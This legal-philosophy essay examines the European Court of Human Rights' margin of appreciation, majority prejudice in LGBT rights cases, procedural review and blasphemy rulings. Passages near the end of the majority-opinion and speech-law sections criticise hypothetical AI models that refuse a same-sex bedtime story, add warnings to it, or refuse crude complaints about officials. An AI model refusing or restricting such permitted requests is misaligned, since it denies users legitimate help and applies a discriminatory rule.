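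Deference is complete when the Court declines to judge a question at all. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of Ann, who is so tired that she decides not to make up her mind about an investment. Her tiredness is a reason not to decide, whatever the merits of the investment. The Court similarly declines to correct a national court's findings of fact or reading of national law, because it is not a court of appeal. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), Ireland had impounded a leased aircraft because European Community law gave it no choice. The Court presumed that Ireland had complied with the Convention, since the Community protected rights in an equivalent way, and did not weigh the seizure itself. In both situations the Court can still intervene, for instance if a national court acted arbitrarily or the protection of rights was manifestly deficient.

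This describes the case law better than either of the others. It also helps classify the democratic argument, but doesn't fully settle where it belongs. Arnardóttir treats a parliament's democratic standing as a reason outside the merits, but she also connects self-government with the idea that a right may be secured in several equally valid ways. If a community's own choice helps make one of those ways right for it, democracy is part of the merits.

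### A right that extends further than its enforcement

Tsarapatsanis takes the structural idea to its conclusion. He borrows the notion of underenforcement from the American constitutional theorist Lawrence Sager, who noticed that the US Supreme Court upholds most economic legislation if it can conceive of any rational basis for it. Sager denied that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection therefore demands so little. Judges were enforcing only part of it, for reasons to do with judges. Applied to Strasbourg, the argument is short:

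1. A right can require more of a state than a particular court is fit to enforce.
2. On some questions the European Court is less fit to judge than national authorities are.
3. On those questions it may properly stop short of the right's full extent.
4. The right keeps that full extent for everyone else whom it binds.

Courts lack time, evidence and power, so it is easy to accept that a right may exceed what one court can enforce. The claim about fitness, however, has to be shown separately for each question, and Tsarapatsanis acknowledges that the research is missing. Even where the claim holds, it supports restraint only if another institution examines the question. Underenforcement by Strasbourg does less harm in a country whose own judges examine the question fully, as the House of Lords did with the detention of foreign terrorism suspects, than in one whose judges only repeat that the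 Court found no violation.

Suppose a foundation runs private schools in Italy and France, may decide for itself what hangs on their walls, and reads *Lautsi* for guidance. If the Grand Chamber ruled on substantive grounds, and ruled correctly, the foundation learns that a crucifix does not in itself fail to respect non-Catholic parents. It can hang one in Padua and none in Lyon, or treat all its schools alike, and local custom or parents' wishes would be a good enough reason for either choice.

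If the ruling was structural, the foundation can learn almost nothing from it about whether to keep its own crucifix on the wall. The foundation is not an international court reviewing a state, and it would not override a parliament by taking the crucifix down. It still has to work out for itself what respecting those parents involves, even though the Convention does not bind it directly. The developer of an AI system that answers questions in both countries could learn no more from such a ruling.

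The argument from expertise may still apply to the foundation to a limited extent. The head teacher in Padua probably understands local families better than a board in Paris does, so the board should ask her, but it need not adopt whatever the Italian education ministry prefers.

### The charge of relativism

In *Z v. Finland* (1997), Judge De Meyer called for the doctrine to be banished. Finnish authorities had compelled the doctors of a woman with HIV to give evidence in a criminal case against her husband, and the Court accepted this, relying partly on the margin of appreciation. De Meyer objected to the relativism he saw in the doctrine. He wrote that human rights leave no room for a margin that lets states "decide what is acceptable and what is not". It is hard to call something a human right if the same act violates it in one country but not in another because the two governments think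 differently.

Tsarapatsanis answers that these critics assume a court's ruling should depend only on what the right means. One can believe that the right has a single correct meaning everywhere and also that this Court has good, equally objective reasons not to enforce all of it. This reply defeats the charge, but it also means accepting that the Court may leave real violations without a remedy. Follesdal (2021) asks whether deference to states is consistent with the Court's mandate to protect human rights, which is the more pressing complaint for someone who has lost a case in Strasbourg.

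A defender of the substantive concept can reply instead that states may protect the same right through different institutions. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Court accepted that some states try serious crimes before juries while others use professional judges. Either system can provide a fair trial, and one can accept this without thinking that fairness is a matter of local opinion. Tripkovic (2021), in *A New Philosophy for the Margin of Appreciation and European Consensus*, is readier to grant part of De Meyer's premise, arguing that the existence of human rights ultimately depends on social practices and that their justification rests on several values.

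Neither the structural nor the substantive reply covers every case. Dominic McGoldrick, in *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation* (2016), notes that the width of the margin depends partly on whether a law reflects the "profound moral views" of a state's people, as in the Irish abortion case *A, B and C*. There the majority's opinion counts as a reason against the applicant, whether or not the right allows several answers. De Meyer's objection is strongest in such cases, especially if the opinion is only prejudice.

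### The Human Rights Committee's refusal

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors compliance with the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which protects many of the same rights in more than 170 states. In *General Comment No. 34* (2011), its guidance on freedom of expression, the Committee wrote that the scope of this freedom "is not to be assessed by reference to a 'margin of appreciation'". The Committee decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary, and the state must show precisely what threat it faced.

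The Committee has not always been so firm. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), about the censorship of broadcasts on homosexuality, it allowed national authorities "a certain margin of discretion" because public morals differ widely. This may explain why Paul writes that the Committee has used the doctrine implicitly, while McGoldrick writes that it has explicitly rejected it.

The difference can decide a case. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court gave France a wide margin and upheld the country's ban on covering the face in public. Four years later, in *Yaker v. France*, the UN Human Rights Committee found that the same ban violated a Muslim woman's freedom of religion.

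McGoldrick argues that the Committee should change its position and use the margin, as the Strasbourg court does, because each of the margin's central justifications in Strasbourg applies equally to the Covenant. He also insists that the margin is a form of judicial self-restraint and not a right of states.

But the justifications do not all apply equally well to the Committee. The argument from local knowledge is, if anything, stronger, because the Committee's 18 members deal with far more countries. The argument from democracy is weaker, because many parties to the Covenant do not hold free elections, so their governments cannot claim to speak for the people who live under the rule. There is also less reason to fear that an outside body will override national institutions, since the Committee's findings do not bind a state as a Strasbourg judgment does. McGoldrick's case for a margin would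 be more persuasive if the margin varied with the quality of a country's institutions, though the Committee might find it awkward to tell some governments that they deserved less trust than others.

Born, Morris and Forrest (2020) argue in *A Margin of Appreciation* that the doctrine should be kept out of international law in the vast majority of cases. They report that most international tribunals have rejected it as a rule of law, and they prefer that judges rely on the text and purpose of the treaty at issue. Dropping the phrase would not end deference. The Committee refuses the margin of appreciation by name, but it regularly leaves findings of fact and the interpretation of national law to a country's own courts, unless these acted arbitrarily or denied justice. That is close to what Arnardóttir calls complete deference.

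## Majority prejudice as a limit on latitude

The Court sometimes widens a state's margin because a law reflects what most of its people believe about right and wrong, but it does not do so for a majority's bias against a minority, which cannot by itself justify restricting a Convention right. This distinction is hard to apply because people seldom call their own view a bias, and governments defending such restrictions usually cite morals, the family or children.

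### Two discharges from the Royal Air Force

In June 1994 an anonymous caller told the Royal Air Force that Jeanette Smith, a nurse in her sixth year of service, was a lesbian. A month earlier the air force had recalled Graeme Grady, a sergeant, from Washington after his commander's nanny began to suspect he was gay. Investigators questioned both about their sex lives, and asked Smith whether she and her partner had a sexual relationship with their 16-year-old foster daughter. Both had very good records, but the air force discharged them because the Ministry of Defence excluded all homosexuals from the armed forces.

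In Strasbourg, the British government asked for a wide margin because national security was at stake. It argued that openly gay colleagues would damage morale and therefore fighting power, and relied on a survey in which most service personnel opposed any change. It conceded that neither applicant had done anything wrong. Its best argument was that the risk to the armed forces was real even if intolerance lay behind some of these attitudes.

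In *Smith and Grady v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that discharging armed forces personnel for being gay violated their right to private life. The Court doubted the Ministry of Defence's survey of attitudes in the forces because ministry staff had run it, often without anonymity and with leading questions. But even if the results were representative, the problems predicted if gay people served came solely from the attitudes of heterosexual personnel. So far as those attitudes amounted to "a predisposed bias on the part of a heterosexual majority", they could not justify the discharges, any more than hostility to people of another race could.

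The judges also wanted specific evidence of damage to morale and found none, though they accepted that a change of policy would cause some difficulties. The armed forces already dealt with racial and sexual harassment through codes of conduct and discipline, and the government had not shown that these would fail against soldiers who mistreated gay colleagues.

The policy made no moral judgment on homosexuality, as a senior officer had confirmed in writing. So the Court did not have to decide how to treat a government's claim that it was defending the nation's morals, an argument Russia soon made.

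### Marches, banners and marriages in Russia

Nikolay Alekseyev tried to hold gay rights marches in Moscow in 2006, 2007 and 2008, and the city banned them every year. The authorities said they feared violence from opponents. The government added that the marches would offend the religious and moral feelings of most Russians, and that states had a wide margin on such matters because Europe had no common approach. In *Alekseyev v. Russia* (2010), the Court unanimously found violations of the freedom of assembly and the ban on discrimination. It said the police should have dealt with any counter-demonstrators who threatened violence. The mayor had said publicly that he would never allow such marches, which suggested to the Court that disapproval was the main reason for the bans.

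The judges also distinguished between whether gay couples should be able to marry or adopt and whether gay people could campaign for such rights, two questions the government had conflated. European states disagreed only about the first. The Court added that a minority's rights would mean little if it could exercise them only once the majority accepted it. LGB Alliance (2023), a British group that later intervened in another Russian case, noted that Russia had still not complied with the judgment by allowing a Pride event in Moscow.

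*Bayev v. Russia* (2017) concerned laws against promoting homosexuality among minors. Courts had fined three men for holding up banners, including one outside a school in Ryazan with the message that homosexuality is normal. The government argued that the laws protected morals, children's health and the country's birth rate, and that most Russians resented any display of same-sex relationships. The Court found, by six votes to one, that Russia had violated the men's freedom of expression and the ban on discrimination. The banners were neither sexually explicit nor aggressive, and the government could not explain how they might change a child's sexual orientation. The Russian judge, Dedov, dissented, arguing that the majority had given too little weight to children's private lives.

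The Court conceded in *Bayev* that popular feeling can matter when a state relies on morals. But it distinguished public support for extending a right from public hostility as a reason to narrow one. Russia tested that distinction in a case brought by three same-sex couples whom the authorities had refused to let marry. Russian law offered them no other legal status. The government cited polls in which 69% of Russians opposed any recognition of same-sex couples and 59% thought gay people should not have equal rights. It pointed out that in *Oliari* (2015), a case against Italy, the Court had counted public support for same-sex couples in the applicants' favour.

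In *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the same-sex couples by 14 votes to 3. The judges said that Italian public opinion had not been decisive in *Oliari*. They called support for the traditional family legitimate, even praiseworthy, but saw no evidence that recognising same-sex couples would harm it, since men and women could still marry as before. Russia therefore had to provide some form of legal recognition, though it could largely choose the form, which did not have to be marriage.

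Of the three dissenters, Judge Poláčková objected only to the Russian judge still sitting after Russia had left the Convention. Judge Wojtyczek thought the Court was adding a right that states had never agreed to. Judge Lobov thought it was forcing social change on 17 states with almost half the Council of Europe's population. Two articles on the website Verfassungsblog disagreed on much the same point. *The many troubles of the Fedotova judgment* (2023) described the ruling as outside judicial pressure in a politically sensitive area, while a reply, *No New Rights in Fedotova*, argued that the Court had interpreted an existing right in light of present-day conditions.

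### Fairy tales in Lithuania and a children's law in Hungary

A week after *Fedotova*, the Grand Chamber decided *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023). Neringa Macatė had written a book of six fairy tales for children of about nine or ten, and in two of them people of the same sex fell in love. After complaints, the publisher, a university, suspended distribution for a year. It then resumed distribution and, on the national media inspectorate's recommendation, added labels warning that the book might harm children under 14.

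The Court unanimously found a violation of the freedom of expression. Governments seldom lose on whether their restriction has a legitimate aim, but Lithuania did. The judges found that its aim was to keep children from information that presented same-sex relationships as equivalent to others, and that the Convention does not allow this aim. Nothing else in the stories could be considered unsuitable for children. By 12 votes to 5, the judges declined to rule separately on discrimination.

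Hungary went further in June 2021 with a law that barred minors from content portraying or promoting homosexuality or gender reassignment. The law's title paired the protection of children with tougher treatment of paedophiles. The European Commission challenged it in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which applies EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary on every ground. According to its press release on the case, *Values of the European Union* (2026), member states have latitude to decide which content may harm minors, but must use it without discriminating. Hungary had assumed that any portrayal of homosexuality harms children, whatever its content. A state can keep unsuitable programmes from children without singling out a sexual orientation. The judges also found that the law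 breached human dignity by treating a group of people as a threat to society solely because of who they were. Hungary could not rely on its national identity as a defence.

For the first time in a case against a member state, the judges found a separate breach of Article 2 of the EU treaty, which lists the Union's founding values. Sieps' *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), a Swedish policy analysis, stresses that the threshold for such a finding is high, because it requires structural rules that seriously and systematically violate fundamental rights. A lesser measure such as the Lithuanian label, which did breach a right, might well fall below that threshold.

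Viktor Orbán's government, which had passed the Hungarian law, lost an election nine days before the ruling. In September the new government introduced a bill to remove the ban (B.T., *Ungarsk regering vil rulle anti-LGBTQ+-lov tilbage efter EU-dom*, 2026).

### Telling a moral view from a prejudice

The judges have never stated a single test, but the cases suggest asking whether the state would still have a reason for the restriction if the majority did not disapprove of the people affected. There must be evidence for that reason, and the state must apply it to comparable conduct by people whom the majority likes. Sincere disapproval is not enough, since the Court assumed that many British soldiers sincerely held the views they gave in the survey and still did not accept those views as sufficient justification.

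Lithuania's label depended on whether the couple in a children's story was same-sex. If Lithuania had instead labelled every children's story with a romance in it, many parents would have thought the rule silly, but the Court could have accepted it as a cautious view of childhood because it would have treated a prince and a princess the same as two princesses.

A ban on slaughtering animals without first stunning them is harder to classify. Two Belgian regions introduced one, and Muslims and Jews complained that it interfered with religious slaughter. In *Executief van de Moslims van België v. Belgium* (2024), the Court unanimously found no violation and accepted that concern for animals can be part of public morals. That reason does not depend on disliking the people affected. Animals can suffer whoever kills them, there was scientific support for stunning, and the majority's own slaughterhouses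 had to follow the same rule. The applicants could argue that the rules were inconsistent, because they did not restrict hunting. Some voters may have supported the ban because they disliked Muslims. Their motives do not make the law wrong if others can support it for a good reason, but they are a reason to look closely at the exemptions.

The French face-covering ban that the Court upheld in *S.A.S.* does worse. France said that people in an open society need to see each other's faces, and the Court accepted this as part of "living together". The law did not mention religion, but it mainly affected a group that the French authorities had put at about 1,900 women, and it exempted face coverings worn for sport, festivals and health. France had little evidence of any harm beyond the discomfort some people may feel when they can't see a stranger's face. The Court was also concerned about Islamophobic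 remarks made during the debate on the law. If it had demanded the kind of specific evidence it wanted in *Smith and Grady*, France would probably have lost.

The test therefore identifies a restriction based only on prejudice, as in Lithuania, more reliably than one that also has a respectable but weak justification. The result also depends on how much evidence the judges demand, and in *S.A.S.* they demanded rather little.

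### Whether judges only relabel what they reject

A sceptic can say that "prejudice" is the judges' word for moral views they do not share. Many religious people believe that sex belongs only in marriage between a man and a woman, a moral doctrine with a long history that they apply to adultery as well as homosexuality. In *Fedotova*, Judge Lobov accused the majority of inconsistency for passing over *A, B and C*, in which the Court deferred to Irish moral views on abortion. He could ask why the Court did not give Russian moral views the same weight.

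The best reply is that the Court has to decide whether a moral view is a sufficient reason to deny other people a right, not whether the view is false or the people who hold it are bigots. Judge Pavli, who agreed with the Court's majority on private life, wrote that majorities may have their own idea of a good marriage but may not use it to exclude sexual minorities from legal protection. Letsas explains such limits by treating a right as a bar on certain kinds of reason, so that disapproval does not count however many people feel it. This also helps distinguish the Irish case from *Fedotova*. Supporters of the Irish law claimed to be preventing harm to others, because they believed they were protecting the unborn. In *Fedotova*, the government could name nobody who would lose anything if the couples gained a legal status.

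The reply is persuasive, but it is not morally neutral. The Convention lists the protection of morals as a legitimate aim separately from the protection of other people's rights, so a state may sometimes restrict conduct that harms nobody in particular. A judge who always requires a victim leaves almost no role for that separate aim. The reply is strongest where a restriction singles people out for a trait such as race or sexual orientation, because the Convention forbids discrimination. In other cases the sceptic has a point, and the judges should admit that they are weighing moral views.

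### Minorities that keep losing

In his 1999 article on the margin, Eyal Benvenisti also gave a reason for suspicion that does not depend on anybody's motives. He noted that the usual case for deference relies on national democracy. If a policy affects everyone in roughly the same way, the people it harms can vote against it, and the Court has some reason to trust the result. But when a majority decides how to treat a minority, the burden falls on the minority, which loses the vote and may lose again in courts and ministries that share the majority's assumptions. If an international court then defers to the national decision, it defers to the process that failed the minority. Benvenisti concluded that the Court should allow no margin in such conflicts.

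The foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain detained after 2001 are a clear example, since they had no vote with which to object.

In his *Fedotova* dissent, Judge Wojtyczek rejected the assumption that courts necessarily protect minorities better than parliaments do. He also argued that the judges in the majority were inconsistent, because they said a minority's rights cannot depend on acceptance by the rest of society but relied on the fact that 30 states already recognised same-sex couples. If recognition by 30 parliaments can establish a right, minorities still depend on majorities in other countries. This is a fair criticism of how the Court uses consensus, and Benvenisti had made a similar one, but it does not show that the Court should defer to the state in which the minority lost.

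A more practical problem is that every vote has losers. Hunters, smokers and landlords all lose sometimes, and Benvenisti's argument would be too broad if it ruled out deference to the state in all their cases. It works best for groups that lose repeatedly because others will not form alliances with them. Landlords usually find allies, but same-sex couples in Russia could not, and the propaganda laws then made it very hard for them to campaign for support.

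### A model fitted to majority opinion

Suppose a developer wants its model to respect each country's values. It surveys a representative sample of people in one country and trains the model to give the answer most of them favour. If 69% oppose any recognition of same-sex couples, the model learns to give that answer.

That figure doesn't show whether the 69% hold a moral view that deserves deference or a prejudice that doesn't. A survey on stunning animals could produce the same percentage. Testing for prejudice requires examining reasons, evidence and consistency, but the training data contain only the number of people who chose each answer. A larger sample would measure the size of the majority more accurately, but it wouldn't help distinguish a moral view from a prejudice.

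The method also reproduces the problem that Benvenisti described. If 30 people in a sample of 1,000 are gay, their answers will rarely change which option comes first, even on questions about their own lives. The state may also have influenced the majority's answers. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights told the Court in *Fedotova* that acceptance of sexual minorities had fallen in countries whose leaders promoted homophobic policies. A model fitted to opinion in such a country would partly reflect the government's campaign.

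The majority's view is also not always as clear as a government suggests. Hungary held a referendum on its children's law in April 2022. According to Ellerton (2026), in *European Court of Human Rights*, civil society groups urged people to spoil their ballots, about 1.7 million did, and the referendum failed for lack of valid votes. The election commission treated the groups' campaign as an abuse of rights, and on 3 November 2026 the Strasbourg court held that Hungary had violated the Convention by sanctioning the groups.

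A model can still accurately tell a user that most people in a country oppose same-sex marriage. It goes wrong when it treats that opinion as a rule for its own conduct. For example, a father might ask for a bedtime story about two princesses who marry, and the model might refuse or add the kind of warning that Lithuania put on Macatė's book, even though it would write the same story about a prince and a princess without comment. This can happen without any law requiring it, so it differs from the legal bans on LGBTQ content for which OpenAI reportedly plans notices to users.

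The developer could improve the survey by asking people for their reasons, or by asking half the sample the same question about a prince and a princess. A large gap between the answers would be good evidence that people were reacting to the couple and not to the romance. But the survey cannot justify a rule of disregarding opinions that fail this check, since most respondents might want the model to follow those opinions anyway. The developer has to justify the rule on other grounds, and the model will then deliberately depart from majority opinion on these questions.

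## Deference that depends on how a state deliberated

Procedural review means judging a restriction partly by how carefully a country's parliament and courts considered it. Suppose two countries have the same statute against insulting religious belief, and each fines a printer 300 euros for Marta's poster. In the first country, parliament heard from clergy, artists and police before it voted, and the judge explained why the satire did not excuse the poster. In the second, parliament passed the statute in an afternoon, and the judge wrote a two-line judgment. The Strasbourg court may accept the first country's fine and reject the second's.

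### Procedure as a right, as evidence and as a substitute

Sometimes the Convention gives a person a right to the procedure itself. In *W. v. the United Kingdom* (1987), a local authority had placed a man's child with long-term foster parents and stopped his visits. The Court found that the United Kingdom had violated his right to family life because the authority had not involved him enough in its decisions. It did not have to decide whether the child should have stayed in contact with him.

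More often, the Court treats good procedure as evidence that the result is proportionate. A parliament that has studied a problem and compared several solutions is less likely to have chosen an excessive one. Kleinlein (2019), in *The Procedural Approach of the European Court of Human Rights*, calls this integrated procedural review. The Court still reviews the restriction itself and considers the quality of national decision-making as one factor.

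The Court can also review the national courts' procedure instead of judging the result. It checks whether national judges applied the right criteria, and if they did, it accepts their answer unless it has strong reasons to disagree. It does this mainly when two people's rights conflict, as when a magazine publishes photographs of a celebrity's private life. *Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation* describes this approach as a presumption of complete deference. The ministers who adopted the Chișinău Declaration endorsed the same "strong reasons" standard.

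If the Court treats a state's procedure only as evidence that a measure is justified, a bad enough result can outweigh it, but if the Court reviews the procedure instead of the measure, it may never find out that the result is bad. The judges seldom say which they are doing, and Kleinlein notes that in some judgments the discussion of parliament seems to have replaced the rest of the analysis.

### Prisoners' votes and political advertising

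British law barred convicted prisoners from voting. John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged the ban, and the government asked the Court to respect Parliament's choice. In *Hirst*, the Grand Chamber ruled for him by 12 votes to 5. It found no evidence that Parliament had "ever sought to weigh the competing interests" or to assess whether a blanket ban was proportionate.

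The ban in *Hirst* also applied automatically, whatever the prisoner's offence or length of sentence, so it might have failed even if it had been well debated. In *Greens and M.T.* (2010), the United Kingdom asked the Court to reconsider, pointing to the debate that *Hirst* had provoked at home, but the Court refused. Kleinlein takes this to mean that the quality of a debate matters more than its existence, and observes that British critics had mostly attacked the Court's powers and said little about the right to vote. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban, but the Grand Chamber reaffirmed *Hirst* the next year in a case against Italy.

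A British ban on political advertising fared better before the Court. The campaign group Animal Defenders International wanted to broadcast a 20-second television advertisement showing a girl in chains in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared advertisements refused it in 2005, because the law banned political advertising on television and radio and defined "political" widely enough to cover campaign groups at any time of year. The group had a strong case, because states normally have little latitude over speech on matters of public interest and the Court had ruled against Switzerland over a very similar ban in 2001.

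In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found no violation, by nine votes to eight. The majority began its proportionality assessment with the ban's history. An official committee had reviewed the ban in 1998. The government then consulted on a new law, examined the Swiss judgment and disclosed its own legal advice. Parliament's human rights committee, the Electoral Commission and the broadcasting regulator all supported the ban, and Parliament passed it in 2003 without a dissenting vote. Two British courts then tested it against Article 10, and every judge upheld it. The Grand Chamber gave "considerable weight" to all this.

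The Court had other reasons too. The ban covered only paid advertising on two media, and the group could still use the internet, the press and discussion programmes. Wealthy interests could easily have exploited exceptions for small charities. But the majority was a single vote, so the procedure may well have decided the case. Judge Bratza, who voted with the majority, contrasted the depth of Parliament's examination with the lack of any in *Hirst*.

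Five of the dissenters could not see how essentially the same ban could be unnecessary in Swiss democracy and necessary in British democracy. In their view, a fair and careful debate may help the Court understand why a state wants a restriction, but it doesn't relax the test the restriction must pass. Judge Tulkens, joined by two others, criticised the debate. Its references to other countries were brief and selective, mostly to the United States, and the government could point to no expert report on whether a narrower ban would work. Her criticism is harder to answer, because she accepts that deliberation counts but questions whether Parliament did enough of the kind that matters. Many official bodies had endorsed the ban, but their endorsements are weak evidence that anyone had looked hard for an alternative.

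### Embryos and a courier's video

In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the state's careful deliberation helped justify a rule that allowed no exceptions. A clinic had created embryos from Natallie Evans's eggs and her partner's sperm before surgeons removed her ovaries. The couple separated, he withdrew his consent, and a 1990 Act then required the clinic to destroy the embryos, her last chance of having a genetically related child. The Grand Chamber found no violation by 13 votes to 4, noting that the Act had followed an exceptionally detailed examination of the social, ethical and legal questions.

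Procedure deserves more weight in a dispute like this than in one about advertising. Whatever the law said, one of the two people would lose completely, and no general principle settles whose wish should prevail. A legislature that has studied the problem can at least choose a clear rule and tell people about it before they begin treatment.

In a more recent case, the body that deliberated carefully was a court. In December 2022 Irakli Miladze, a food courier in Tbilisi, had worked at least ten hours in the snow when he posted a TikTok video about the city's bus lanes. He complained that police fined couriers for using them but ignored officials who did the same. Much of the video was obscene abuse of the mayor, city staff and police. It opened with a warning and drew more than 100,000 views. A city court fined him 2,000 lari for disorderly conduct and for insulting police officers. The appeal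 court dismissed the insult charge and cut the fine to the legal minimum of 500 lari, about 180 euros.

In *Miladze v. Georgia* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation and attached "particular importance" to the Georgian courts' reasons. The Georgian courts had accepted that Article 10 applied and that transport policy was a matter of public interest, and they had considered the content, tone, purpose and likely effect of the video. The appeal court had also explained that an earlier Strasbourg judgment in favour of Georgian protesters did not help Miladze because, in its view, his swearing was more than a matter of style and was meant to insult officials. The European Court added that the protesters' obscenity had been about a construction project, whereas Miladze's was about people. It also thought a Georgian court was better placed to judge how such swearing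 sounds in Georgian.

The reasoning was orderly, but one step was weak. The appeal court accepted that the video had contributed to public debate, then concluded that Miladze had aimed only to insult. A person can do both at once, and the European Court did not pursue this. In Verfassungsblog's *The Politics of Provocation* (2026), Gionata Bouché objects that the judges artificially separated Miladze's political complaint from its crude form. He points to earlier cases that protected people who had called a police chief "scum" and a president a "prick".

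Besides procedure, the Court considered the small fine and the video's reach, especially among the young. Natalie Alkiviadou, a researcher quoted in Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Newsletter 13 August 2026* (2026), warns that if reach counts against a speaker, people may lose protection because their message succeeded.

### What counts as good deliberation

The Court has no fixed test, but it usually looks for four things in a national decision:

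- **Evidence.** Russia lost a case about denying parental leave to men partly because it had no expert studies to support its policy.
- **The people affected.** Scholars want the Court to ask how far they could take part, and whether anyone engaged with the views of minorities.
- **Alternatives.** Parliament should have considered less restrictive rules and had reasons for rejecting them.
- **Reasons.** A parliament or court should explain how it weighed the right against the aim. Norway lost a case about ground leases after its parliament extended them without specifically assessing whether the change was fair to landowners.

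Kleinlein finds the Court's use of these factors rather cursory, especially when it assesses parliaments. The Court has often counted a good debate in a state's favour but has seldom counted the lack of one against it. He thinks critics should not expect very precise criteria, since the same factors have to fit the parliaments of every member state.

### Whether the Court has become more deferential

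Robert Spano, then a judge of the Court, argued in 2018 that the Court was entering a "procedural embedding phase", in which it would concentrate more on how states reach decisions. Governments had been asking the Court for restraint since the reform conferences that began in 2010 and led to Protocol 15. Several researchers have tried to measure whether the Court became more restrained.

Mikael Rask Madsen's "Rebalancing European Human Rights" (2018) studied the Court's use of subsidiarity and the margin before and after the 2012 Brighton conference, and concluded that the Court had begun to leave more to states. The Steering Committee's later word count is consistent with a temporary rise.

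In *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020), Stiansen and Voeten studied the results of rulings instead of their wording. They coded the positions that governments took at the reform conferences and used rulings up to 2019 to compare changes in the rate of violations between states that had criticised the Court and similar states that had not. The Court found fewer violations against established democracies that had criticised it. Stiansen and Voeten also found some evidence that governments had recently appointed more deferential judges.

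This is the best evidence that the Court became more lenient towards some states. The comparison rules out explanations that would affect every state equally, such as a general change in the kind of cases that reach Strasbourg. It can't fully rule out that the critics' courts had begun to apply the Convention more carefully, which would also reduce violations. In that case the Court would have been rewarding better procedure, as it claims to do.

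Helfer and Voeten (2022) summarise a study they had published two years earlier. They read every separate opinion in Grand Chamber cases from 1998 to 2018, looking for claims that the majority had quietly overturned earlier case law in the state's favour. Such claims became significantly more common in the last decade of the period. The five dissenters in *Animal Defenders* made this complaint about the Swiss precedent. However, dissenters have an incentive to describe a defeat as a break with the past, and other scholars reject the conclusion that the Court has been retreating.

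More recently, Yildiz and Yüksel (2025) argue in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash* that the Court can hold back selectively on politically prominent issues. An article from Columbia's school of international affairs (SIPA) describes one such retreat, from progressive rulings on refugees and asylum seekers after the reform conferences. Together, the studies offer clearer evidence of leniency towards particular governments and on particular subjects than of a general decline in protection.

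### Unjust laws with good paperwork

A parliament can deliberate at length and still treat people unjustly. France held a months-long parliamentary inquiry before it banned face coverings, and the National Assembly passed the ban by 335 votes to 1. A nearly unanimous vote can mean that the arguments were convincing or that almost nobody in the chamber spoke for the women affected. In *Animal Defenders*, the Court counted it in favour of the UK's ban on broadcast political advertising that nobody in Parliament had voted against it. The campaigners pointed out that the parties in Parliament benefited from the ban, because they received free airtime that campaign groups did not.

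Governments can also stage a debate. A ministry can choose friendly experts, or open a consultation after it has decided. National judges can imitate good reasoning even more easily, by going through the Strasbourg court's criteria to justify a conclusion they have already reached.

Established democracies are likely to gain most from this kind of deference, since they have the committees, regulators and specialist lawyers to produce an impressive record. That advantage is more troubling because Stiansen and Voeten's results suggest that some of these states may also have gained from complaining about the court.

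Kleinlein replies that procedural review can make the Court more demanding. On divisive subjects the Court might otherwise defer without scrutiny, whereas now a government has to show how it reached its decision. He cites research suggesting that national authorities may gather better evidence as a result. Even a debate held only for show leaves a record, which an applicant can use to show that critics received no answer or that officials never costed an alternative. And any state, rich or poor, can improve its procedures.

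These replies justify treating the quality of a state's deliberation as evidence of whether a measure respects rights. They give much weaker support for letting that evidence replace review of the measure itself, because a court that checks only the record of deliberation cannot catch an injustice that was carefully debated.

### Questions for a speech law and for a company's own rules

A company that operates in a country normally has to obey that country's speech laws, even if parliament debated them badly. But it often has some choice about how broadly to read a vague law, whether to challenge an order, and whether to apply the same restriction where the law doesn't require it. Before making these choices, the company could ask questions based on the Court's four factors. Others could ask similar questions about the rules the company writes for itself.

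| | A national speech law | A company's own rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | What harm did parliament or the courts identify, and how did they know about it? | What harm has the company seen, in which countries and how often? |
| People affected | Could the people whose speech the law restricts put their case, and did anyone answer it? | Did the company consult the users it will refuse, as well as the people who complain? |
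| Alternatives | Why did lawmakers reject a narrower offence or a lighter penalty? | Would a warning or an age limit work instead of a refusal? |
| Reasons | Can outsiders read the reasons, and do judges apply them to each case? | Has the company published its reasons, and can a user contest a refusal? |

The Georgian courts do fairly well on these questions. Miladze had a lawyer and several hearings, the judges gave reasons, and the appeal court reduced the fine. But their approval was narrow. The authorities never asked TikTok to remove the video or restrict his account, and the judgment depended on the force of particular insults in Georgian. If a developer cited the judgment to make a chatbot refuse crude complaints about mayors, the chatbot would stop people from saying things that Georgia had only fined a man for saying, including in countries whose courts had never considered the matter.

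The developer would have to justify such a rule itself, and good procedure would help it less than it helps a parliament, because users did not elect the company's policy team and there may be no independent court to examine its reasons. Wide consultation makes a sensible rule more likely, but if a user can show that a refusal is unjustified, the company can't defend the refusal by pointing to how many people it consulted.

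## Blasphemy and religious offence, from films to generated text

The Court has decided real cases much like Marta's invented one. In four of the best known, between 1994 and 2018, it let a state suppress or punish speech that offended believers. In three others, between 2018 and 2022, the state lost. The national laws were fairly similar, so the different outcomes must come from the works themselves, the penalties or the reasons national judges gave.

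### Two films

In May 1985 an arts association in Innsbruck announced six showings of *Das Liebeskonzil* ("Council in Heaven"), a film based on a satirical play of 1894. God appears as a senile old man who kisses the Devil, Jesus as feeble-minded and Mary as wanton. They ask the Devil to punish human immorality, and he devises syphilis. The Catholic diocese complained, and the day before the first showing a judge ordered the film seized. A later forfeiture order made it impossible to show the film anywhere in Austria.

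In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found, by 6 votes to 3, no violation of freedom of expression. It said that anyone who speaks about religion has a duty to avoid, as far as possible, expressions that are "gratuitously offensive" and contribute nothing to public debate. It accepted that the authorities had acted to keep religious peace in Tyrol, where, according to the government, 87% of people were Catholic.

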